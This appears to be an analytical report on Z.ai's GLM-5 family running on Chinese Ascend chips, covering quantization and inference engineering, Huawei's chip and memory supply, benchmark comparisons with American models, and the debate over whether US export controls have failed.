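The model's two published sizes show how many parameters are in the experts. The experts and everything else add up to 744 billion. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, or one thirty-second of them, plus everything else, and that adds up to 40 billion. Both statements are true only if the experts hold about 727 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 17 billion. *GLM-5* describes storing the experts in four-bit integers and the other main blocks in eight-bit integers, which gives roughly these memory needs:

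| Format | Experts | Everything else | Total | Left free on a server with 1,024 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughout | 1,454 GB | 34 GB | 1,488 GB | Doesn't fit |
| 8-bit throughout | 727 GB | 17 GB | 744 GB | 280 GB |
| 4-bit experts, 8-bit rest | 363 GB | 17 GB | 380 GB | 640 GB |

The mixed format saves about 1,100 gigabytes, or three-quarters of the original size. Z.ai says it chose this format to fit the model on one machine, but eight bits throughout would also have fit. The main gain is more room for the KV cache, the stored results for text the model has already read. GLM-5 stores 576 two-byte numbers per token in each of 80 layers, so a 200,000-token conversation takes up about 18 gigabytes. The server has room for about 15 such conversations with eight-bit experts and about 35 with four-bit experts.

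The mixed format also makes the model faster, because the chips read only about 29 gigabytes of active parameters for each token instead of 80.

Four bits allow only 16 values. If most numbers in a group lie between -1 and 1 but one is 15, the 16 values have to cover a range that includes 15, and nearly all the other numbers get rounded to zero. Z.ai used a published method called QuaRot, which mixes the numbers so that none is very large, then reverses the mixing in a later calculation. The team reports no significant loss of accuracy, but gives no test scores for the compressed model in its section on Chinese chips.

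### Keeping the chips busy

An Ascend chip has one kind of unit for multiplying matrices and another for simpler work, such as adding two lists of numbers. If a program runs as many small operations, each one writes its results to memory and the next reads them back. One kind of unit also often waits for the other. Z.ai merged 13 of the operations that prepare data for attention into a single routine that uses both kinds of unit at once. It likewise merged the indexer's operations into one routine that scores the earlier tokens, sets negative scores to zero and picks the highest.

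Other changes hide delays:

- After generating a token, the Ascend chips copy it to the server's ordinary processor, which prepares the next step. Z.ai overlapped the copying with the preparation.
- When chips have to add up their partial results, the software splits the exchange into pieces and sends some while the chips are still calculating.
- If several requests begin with the same text, they share one copy of its cache. This helps coding agents in particular, since they resend a long history with every request.

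The model also uses a small extra module to predict the next few tokens, which the full model then checks in a single pass. That pass requires little more memory reading than generating one token. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per pass, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All of these techniques exist on Nvidia chips too, so Z.ai was mostly catching up with software that Nvidia's customers already had.

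### What Z.ai compared its result with

*GLM-5* reports that one Chinese server performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of deployment when texts are long. It isn't clear what a dual-GPU cluster is. A repost on the investment platform Futu calls them "dual H100 setups", but two H100s together have only 160 gigabytes of memory and couldn't hold GLM-5 even in the mixed format.

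Z.ai probably meant two servers with eight H100s each. The eight-bit version takes 744 gigabytes of memory and one server has only 640, so that version needs two servers. If Z.ai did mean two servers, eight Ascend 910Cs would have matched sixteen H100s, despite having well under half their combined peak arithmetic speed and about half their memory speed.

That is possible, but if the H100s ran the eight-bit version and the Ascends ran the four-bit one, the result partly reflects compression. The mixed format would also fit on a single H100 server. The claimed 50 percent saving could then come mostly from using one server instead of two, and a customer with Nvidia chips could save the same way.

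Z.ai claimed more broadly in its 2025 annual results that its models achieve inference efficiency on Chinese chips "comparable to that of international top-tier chips". It filed the results under its corporate name at the time, Knowledge Atlas.

### The GLM-5.3-Flash preview

The largest public demonstration began on 20 August 2026, when an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services through which programmers use AI models. It was free for a week, with a nearly unlimited quota. On 26 August Z.ai announced that the model was its own GLM-5.3-Flash and that Chinese chips had handled all the traffic.

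Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement on WeChat. Z.ai said it had connected the chips with a high-bandwidth network of its own design and divided the work among three pools. One pool turns images into numbers the model can use, another processes the prompt, and the third generates the answer. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic because the model handles many tokens at once, while generating an answer depends more on memory speed. Separate pools let Z.ai give each job as many chips as it needs.

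Z.ai said these and other changes had tripled performance compared with its first attempt on the same hardware. It also said efficiency and cost per token now matched those of "mainstream" Nvidia GPUs.

The number of chips is less certain. *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验* (龙) cites Z.ai's technical document for a figure of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, whereas English-language reports gave tens of thousands. The February story about GLM-5's training also gave the higher figure. That may be a coincidence, and Z.ai was describing a cluster for inference, not training.

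The cluster handled much less traffic than some reports suggest. OpenCode said the model's provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). 龙 and SemiAnalysis, in a comment the article quotes, both treat this as the actual daily traffic. But Yicai Global puts usage on OpenRouter at 23.2 trillion tokens for the week to 25 August, and Caixin gives a total of 44 trillion on OpenCode. Over the roughly six days the test had been running, the two services together used around 11 trillion tokens a day, about a ninth of the advertised capacity.

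With 100,000 chips, 11 trillion tokens a day is about 1,300 tokens per second for each chip. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and needs about 36 billion operations per token, so each chip would have done at most 46 trillion useful operations per second. That is about 14 percent of an Ascend 910B's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is quite believable. Processing 100 trillion tokens a day would take more than 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which exceeds that peak. Z.ai could process that many tokens only if most were repeated text that the chips could take from the cache. Coding agents repeat a lot of text, so the claim isn't absurd, but it depends on very favourable traffic.

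Z.ai didn't name the chipmaker, give any figures for speed or power use, or say which Nvidia GPU it had used for comparison and at what price. The missing details of the comparison matter most because US controls have made Nvidia chips scarce in China, so matching the cost of an H20 or an old H800 rented in Beijing is much easier than matching Nvidia's newest chips at American prices. 龙 cites the Chinese technology outlet LatePost as saying that the suppliers may have been Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Z.ai declined to comment. Alderson assumes the supplier was Huawei, reasoning that nobody else in China could supply chips on that scale, but several makers together could have done so.

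GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.3, but it would be cheap to serve on any chip, so its low price isn't good evidence that Chinese chips are cheap to run. It has 320 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says its attention step needs only a third of the computation of GLM-5.3's.

Alderson estimates that Huawei's chips produce about a fifth as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's newest. Electricity is usually 10 to 20 percent of the cost of running a cluster, so using five times as much would raise the total cost by 40 to 80 percent if nothing else changed. He bases the estimate partly on judgement, and he assumes each 910C has 96 gigabytes of memory, although the chips in Huawei's Atlas 800 A3 servers have 128. But he also points out that Z.ai runs its models noticeably more slowly than Western companies run the same models, which customers can check.

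Z.ai said in its announcement that this was the first time it had tried serving large-scale traffic from a large cluster of Chinese chips. In June it had said that several Chinese platforms were serving GLM-5.2 online. Both statements can be true if those platforms carried only a small part of GLM-5.2's traffic, in which case other hardware, most likely Nvidia's, probably carried the rest.

### Z.ai's shortage of computing power

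Z.ai ran out of capacity almost as soon as it released GLM-5 in February 2026. Users had to queue, and responses were slow or stuttered. The company expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times and limited sales of its coding subscription, but still couldn't meet demand, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand*. Z.ai raised prices by 30 to 60 percent for subscriptions and by 67 to 100 percent for its API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

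Z.ai then publicly appealed for computing partners. It offered to open its technical interfaces to chipmakers so they could tune GLM-5 together, and invited companies with large pools of chips to help serve the model. Companies don't usually seek such help publicly, so Z.ai had probably found that its existing cloud suppliers couldn't provide enough computing power.

The shortage seems to have lasted through much of the first half of the year, though the evidence is indirect. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports from Z.ai's half-year results that the average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year while token use had grown more than fortyfold. A company with spare chips would have less reason to raise prices while demand grew that fast. Other Chinese developers also raised prices in 2026, and DeepSeek began charging double at peak hours, which makes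 sense only if capacity is tight at those times.

By August the pressure had eased, at least for small models, since Z.ai had enough computing to give away trillions of tokens a day. Its cost of sales had risen from RMB95 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB702 million a year later, mainly because it was paying for more computing. Z.ai said that the cost of generating each token had fallen by about 80 percent since the start of the year and that it was using more Chinese chips for inference. But better software and fuller use of the chips would also have lowered the cost, so the switch to Chinese chips can't account for the whole drop. In July Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares, partly to pay for computing infrastructure.

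### How many chips Huawei can supply

Chinese customers still bought more AI accelerators from Nvidia than from Huawei in 2025. The market research firm IDC put total sales in China at about 4 million, Reuters reported in spring 2026. Nvidia sold about 2.2 million of these. Huawei sold about 800,000, roughly half of the 1.65 million that Chinese companies sold.

These totals count very different chips as equal. Nvidia's H20 does less than half as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's Ascend 910B but reads its memory more than twice as fast, so it is worse for training and often better for generating text. The totals still give a sense of scale. If all 100,000 chips in Z.ai's August cluster had been Huawei's, Z.ai would have needed an eighth of the AI chips Huawei sold in China the year before.

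Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole Ascend range. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips that year. The Bloomberg and Reuters figures are plans described by unnamed sources, and Huawei has reasons to sound confident to customers.

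Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips. Huawei could also sell more chips in 2025 than its Chinese manufacturer could produce, because it had a stock of dies from Taiwan.

### Manufacturing at SMIC

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the dies. SMIC uses what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a version of its 5-nanometre process, which is one generation ahead. (The name is a marketing label and doesn't correspond to the size of any particular part.)

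SMIC is behind mainly because of lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print details too fine for a single pass, it prints one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment, which ruins chips.

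The US put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with a presumption that it would deny licences for equipment needed only for the most advanced chips. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for equipment going to any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. But SMIC had already bought many older machines, which it can still use.

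These controls limit SMIC's output but don't stop it. An Ascend 910B die covers about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's AI dies worked. At that rate, a wafer gives 32 good dies, enough for 16 910C chips. Making 600,000 910Cs would therefore take about 37,500 wafers a year, or around 3,100 a month. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month. Huawei's phone chips and other Chinese designers' AI chips need some of that capacity, but manufacturing alone probably wouldn't stop Huawei from reaching its target.

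Alderson argues that China is very unlikely to produce EUV machines in volume before 2030. A prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory hadn't yet made a working chip when he wrote, and ASML took about 25 years to develop its EUV machines. SMIC can keep improving its yield in the meantime, but each shrink of the circuits takes more passes and costs more.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may be the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of ordinary memory dies joined by thousands of vertical wires. Only three companies make the advanced kind in large volumes: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

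In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to send this memory to China, including memory that the Korean companies make with American technology. The rule covers any stack that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. Even HBM2E, the generation in the 910C, which dates from around 2020, transfers about 4. At the same time, BIS tightened controls on chipmaking tools, including some that Chinese companies would need to make the memory themselves.

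Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 600,000 of them would need 4.8 million. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. Huawei would have to take the rest from supplies it bought before the ban, which it can't easily replace.

Huawei has responded by developing its own memory for the Ascend 950 series. The 950PR, which is meant for reading prompts, uses a cheaper and slower type called HiBL. The 950DT, which is meant for generating text and for training, uses a faster type called HiZQ. There is a good engineering reason for using two types, because reading prompts depends less on memory speed, and Nvidia announced a chip with cheaper memory for the same job in September 2025. The split could also mean, as Alderson infers, that Huawei can't make enough of the fast type.

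Micron made HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, without EUV machines, so his further claim that the newest high-bandwidth memory can't be made without them goes too far. Much of the difficulty is in stacking and joining the dies without ruining them, and Chinese companies could improve at that while the ban on EUV machines continues.

### How Chinese is an Ascend chip?

Many of the Ascend chips in use by early 2026 contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules. But in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had apparently made the die for a Chinese company called Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after discovering that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered.

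The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials in March 2025 as saying that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis later put the figure at 2.9 million. Two million dies would be enough to make about a million 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei sold in China in 2025. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, along with HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix.

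BIS tried to close this route in January 2025. A manufacturer such as TSMC must now presume that a chip made at 16 nanometres or below needs a licence if it has more than about 30 billion transistors, unless an approved designer or packaging company confirms otherwise. The rule could not affect the stock of dies that Huawei already had.

Even if Z.ai did train GLM-5.2's base on Ascend chips, it may have relied on foreign manufacturing. A cluster that finished the training in January 2026 would probably have contained chips from 2024 and 2025, when Huawei was using the Taiwanese dies. The claim that the model was trained on chips China can make for itself is therefore much harder to support than the claim that it was trained without Nvidia chips.

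The newer chips should rely less on foreign parts. Huawei presents the memory in the 950 series as its own, and the Taiwanese stock is finite. But SMIC's factories still depend on machines from ASML and from American and Japanese companies, and those machines need spare parts and maintenance.

### The gap with Nvidia

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study from the Council on Foreign Relations, former US government official Chris McGuire compared the chips that Huawei and Nvidia had announced for the next few years. He compared their total processing performance, the score that US export rules use, and combined the scores with estimates of how many chips each company would make.

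On this measure, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be about 17 times as powerful by late 2027. The 2027 figure fits the companies' announcements. Nvidia's plans implied about 35,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second for its Rubin Ultra chip, while Huawei had announced 2,000 trillion for the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

The gap in total output was wider. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, McGuire projected that its chips would supply 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

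Huawei's newer chips have so far done little to narrow the gap with Nvidia's. McGuire pointed out that by Huawei's own figures, the 950PR would be less powerful than the 910C. It was due to do 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, a score of 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. When Huawei launched its first card with the chip, the Atlas 350, in March 2026, it listed about 1,560 trillion four-bit operations per second, a score of only about 6,200. Nvidia's current Rubin chip does around 35,000 trillion four-bit operations per second on Alderson's figures, a score of 140,000. That is nearly 12 times the 910C's score, and the gap has more than doubled in a year, as McGuire expected.

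The score makes Huawei's chips look somewhat worse than they are for serving models. It counts only arithmetic, but generating text also depends heavily on memory speed, and Rubin's memory is about seven times as fast as the 910C's. The 950 series also supports FP8, so programmers can use it without converting models to integers. McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but Chinese companies can't buy most of those chips. Z.ai's practical alternative to an Ascend is an old or weakened Nvidia chip, or a rented one.

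Huawei tries to make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 supernode, which it planned to release in late 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs to work almost like one machine. This suits inference, because a company with cheap electricity can spread its users across many slower chips. But a full supernode needs 8,192 chips with the faster memory, which Alderson suspects Huawei can't make enough of.

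## Does the case show that US export controls have failed?

The case does not by itself show that the controls have failed. US officials mostly presented them as a way to keep a lead over China, which is a less ambitious goal than stopping Chinese companies from building good models. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best American models when Z.ai released it. The case is mainly evidence against the expectation that the controls would keep Chinese companies years behind.

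Tom's Hardware made the argument for failure in its June article on the model. It has four steps:

1. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 without American chips.
2. GLM-5.2 is close to the best American models.
3. The US designed its chip controls to keep a result like this out of reach.
4. So the controls have "evidently failed".

The article adds that a good model doesn't show Huawei's chips have caught up with Nvidia's. The Next Web makes the milder claim that the controls "aimed to slow" Chinese AI.

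The claim that GLM-5.2 was trained on Huawei chips is unconfirmed, and Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 suggests that the company did at least some reinforcement learning on other hardware. But the argument that export controls have failed has other weaknesses, which would remain even if Z.ai confirmed that it had used only Huawei's Ascend chips.

GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test* is about a different control, the June order that stopped Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 to foreigners. The firm argues that Washington wrote its rules for physical goods, whereas a model file has "no serial number, no facility, and no provenance chain". This is a fair point about controlling models, but it doesn't apply to chips, which are physical goods with serial numbers.

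### How close GLM-5.2 came to the best American models

Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to Louie in *TAI #210*, a newsletter from the training company Towards AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also ranked higher, so GLM-5.2 was fourth, or third without Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, notes that no Chinese model had made the global top three on a major benchmark before.

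The table shows GLM-5.2's results on this and other tests. Z.ai reported the SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench scores itself, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. The last five rows come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

| Test | Source of GLM-5.2's score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
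|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 (mixed tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 51 | 56 | — | 60 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office tasks, Elo rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1,266 | 1,356 | — | 1,587 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Z.ai | 62.1 | — | 58.6 | — |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Z.ai | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | — |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | CAISI | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | — |
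| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | — |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | CAISI | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | — |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | CAISI | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | — |
| ExploitBench (writing attack code) | CAISI | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | — |

Elo ratings rank competitors by how often they beat each other. Under the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's office work to GLM-5.2's about 86 percent of the time, and Opus 4.8's about 63 percent of the time.

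GLM-5.2 looks strongest on exam questions and well-known public tests. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on its problems. Problems from public tests often leak into training data, and developers tune their models towards tests that customers look at. GLM-5.2 may also be worse at the kind of work PortBench involves. Either way, the public scores make it look closer to the American models than it is.

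To compare models across all its tests, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't neutral, and outsiders can't check the PortBench results. But CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores before relying on its own set-up. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, which an agency trying to belittle the model probably wouldn't have said.

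David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was more impressed. He told the *All-In* podcast that GLM-5.2 was "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and "right up there with GPT 5.5", according to AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). His assessment fits the Intelligence Index fairly well but not PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high.

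So GLM-5.2 was near the frontier if six months counts as near.

### The gap since June

Chinese models kept gaining on American ones over the summer. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage of performance. Its estimate fell from 9 percent in May to a record low of 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

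GLM-5.2 lost its place as the leading open model in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by CAISI, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in August. Fable 5 had scored 60 in June, so Z.ai matched it in about two months, if Artificial Analysis hadn't changed the index in the meantime. By October the AI gap with the US was down to around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

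By 8 December, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places on the Intelligence Index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.4, had 42, and the older GLM-5.2 would presumably score lower.

Some of this reversal comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis revises its index, and scores on different versions aren't comparable. GLM-5, for example, scored 50 on version 4.0 in February, while the better GLM-5.1 scored only 40 on version 4.1. Version 5 gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55 percent to complex agent tasks, the areas where CAISI had found GLM-5.2 weakest. December's 18-point gap therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the four-point gap that Huxiu gives for January.

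But the new test can't fully explain the wider gap. In just over a month before the article, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which increased the gap from 12 points to 18. That looks like a real change, since American companies had released several new models in quick succession.

Z.ai has also lost its price advantage. In June, customers liked GLM-5.2 because it was cheap. On the December index, GLM-5.4 costs an average of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01. The higher cost may be because Z.ai's models need more tokens to finish a task, as The Next Web noted of GLM-5.2. Scarce computing power could also be keeping the price up.

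Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, citing the export controls, immature chip systems and a crackdown on copying American models. A lag of six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. The lag was about the same in the spring, but models now improve more in a month than they did then, so the difference in ability is probably larger.

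### What US officials said the controls were for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the controls' aim in September 2022, three weeks before the first big chip rule. He said the US used to think it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the resulting policy "freeze-in-place", because it tried to hold the chips China could buy at a fixed level while American ones improved. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, expected less of the policy, telling the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

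The Trump administration added the aim of protecting American chipmakers' market share. In July 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that Sacks defended the decision by saying that the US was not selling its "latest and greatest chips" but could "deprive Huawei" of business by competing with it. That September he wrote that it was "time for Washington to update its assumptions with regard to export controls", according to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025).

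GLM-5.2 bears on these aims in different ways.

If the aim was to prevent Chinese companies from training a good model, the controls had failed well before GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek's R1 was already close to the American frontier in January 2025. But that aim was never realistic. About 2,000 Nvidia H800s could have pre-trained GLM-5 in four months. Customers in China bought around 4 million AI chips in 2025 alone, and no export rule can leave that many chips in a country and stop one company from getting 2,000.

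**Whether the controls have slowed China down** is the most important test for Sullivan's aim, but one model can't settle it, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. Suppose Chinese labs would have been one month behind US labs without the controls and are six months behind with them. The controls would then have set them back five months, but a new Chinese model would still look impressively close.

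There is good evidence that the controls raised costs for Chinese companies, which have paid for weaker chips, smuggled chips and a lot of extra engineering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

The controls have been least successful at holding back Huawei. It has become the main Chinese supplier of AI chips, and many of its customers would have preferred Nvidia's if they could have bought them freely.

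Tom's Hardware's third step is therefore too strong. A defender of the controls could accept the rest of the argument and still deny that they failed, because the US only needed American companies to have better models than Z.ai's.

### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the most prominent critic of the controls. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he said in Taipei in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the restrictions had given Chinese companies a reason and the money to develop their own chips. An Nvidia spokesperson repeated the argument that December, saying that three years of "overbroad export controls" had fuelled America's foreign competitors.

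If Z.ai did train GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, it would be a good example for Jensen Huang's argument that export controls help Huawei. Huawei learns from every large customer that finds bugs in its software, and Z.ai would have had no reason to put up with those bugs if it had free access to Nvidia chips. Nvidia could also lose such customers permanently, because a company that has rebuilt its training software for Ascend chips may not switch back if Washington relaxes the rules.

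Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the first chip rule. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, Chinese officials hesitated to accept them. "They're rejecting our chips," Sacks said within the week, in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing later approved some purchases, but its reluctance counts against the view that the US can hold back Huawei by selling more Nvidia chips.

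Both sides have a point. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips before the controls began, but AI companies mostly kept buying from Nvidia until the controls made that difficult. The controls probably did speed up the switch to Huawei, as critics say. But separate rules restrict the machines and memory needed to make Ascend chips, so Huawei can't meet the extra demand.

Huang also argues that the controls cost American companies sales that would pay for research. He has an obvious interest in the question, though that doesn't make him wrong. He has put the Chinese data centre market at $50 billion a year, while analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated about $10 billion a year for the H200 if China accepted it. The usual reply is that Nvidia has been selling nearly every chip it can get made, so chips that don't go to China go to other buyers. That's true during a shortage,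 but it wouldn't be if demand elsewhere fell.

Sacks is often grouped with Huang, but his remarks about GLM-5.2 concerned the regulation of American AI companies, not chip controls. He drew the lesson on the podcast that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", shortly after the government had made Anthropic withdraw its best model. He said much the same when Kimi K3 came out in July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He complained about bans on new data centres and plans for federal agencies to approve models before release, and called for a "pro-export vision". He could believe all of this and still think the chip controls had slowed China.

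*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the US has bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, regardless of who has the best model. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models for usage on OpenRouter in July. A six-month lead is worth less if most of the world's programmers are happy with a free model that is six months old. The December prices weaken this argument, since the cheapest good models are now American, but anyone can still download GLM-5.2 and run it without permission from a company or government.

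### What one model says about computing power

Defenders of the controls point out that a lab can train one good model and still be short of chips for everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success didn't mean the controls had failed, since he would expect a company with a moderate number of chips to produce a strong model. A year later, at Davos, he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so he has an interest in the matter.

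His point about DeepSeek applies to Z.ai as well. Pre-training and mid-training the GLM-5 base took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly 70 times as much, or perhaps 50 times once Z.ai's post-training is included. GLM-5.2 is good evidence that a company can do well with a modest amount of computing, but very weak evidence about how much computing China has.

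Critics can reply that if Z.ai came within six months of the frontier with a fiftieth of the computing power, then computing power, and therefore controls on it, may not matter much. This is their best argument, and it looked strong in the summer of 2026.

The argument that export controls have failed looks weaker in December, because American labs have found more uses for their chips. Anthropic and OpenAI now have large numbers of AI agents doing research. Huxiu reports that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent, and that agents do an average of 5.7 days' work per day for each OpenAI researcher, up from half a day. According to an estimate in the same article, a leading American lab has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. That lets it run far more agents, and if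 agents speed up research, its lead may grow.

Chinese developers have said similar things. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap with the US might be widening, even though Chinese open models were doing well. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same event that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the top American labs within three to five years. He said that American labs could devote enormous computing power to research, while his team needed most of its chips to serve customers. Tang was more optimistic in June, after the release of GLM-5.2, when he told Elon Musk that Z.ai could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027.

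Z.ai's shortage of computing power in early 2026 also suggests that the controls are constraining the company, but doesn't prove it. American labs ran short of chips in the same period because demand for AI grew faster than anyone could build data centres, and Beijing made the shortage worse for Chinese companies by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. However, Z.ai raised about $4 billion in July and still couldn't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, which an American company with that much money could have ordered and waited for.

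### Efficient design and methods from DeepSeek

GLM-5.2's score depends on its design and Z.ai's methods as well as the number and make of the chips. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token, which takes about one-nineteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would. Z.ai also borrowed several money-saving methods from DeepSeek, which publishes its research.

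*GLM-5* describes three of these. Compressed attention saves memory, and sparse attention cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. The third is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts the same problem many times (32, in Z.ai's case) and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. GRPO doesn't need the second large model that older methods use to predict how well each attempt will go.

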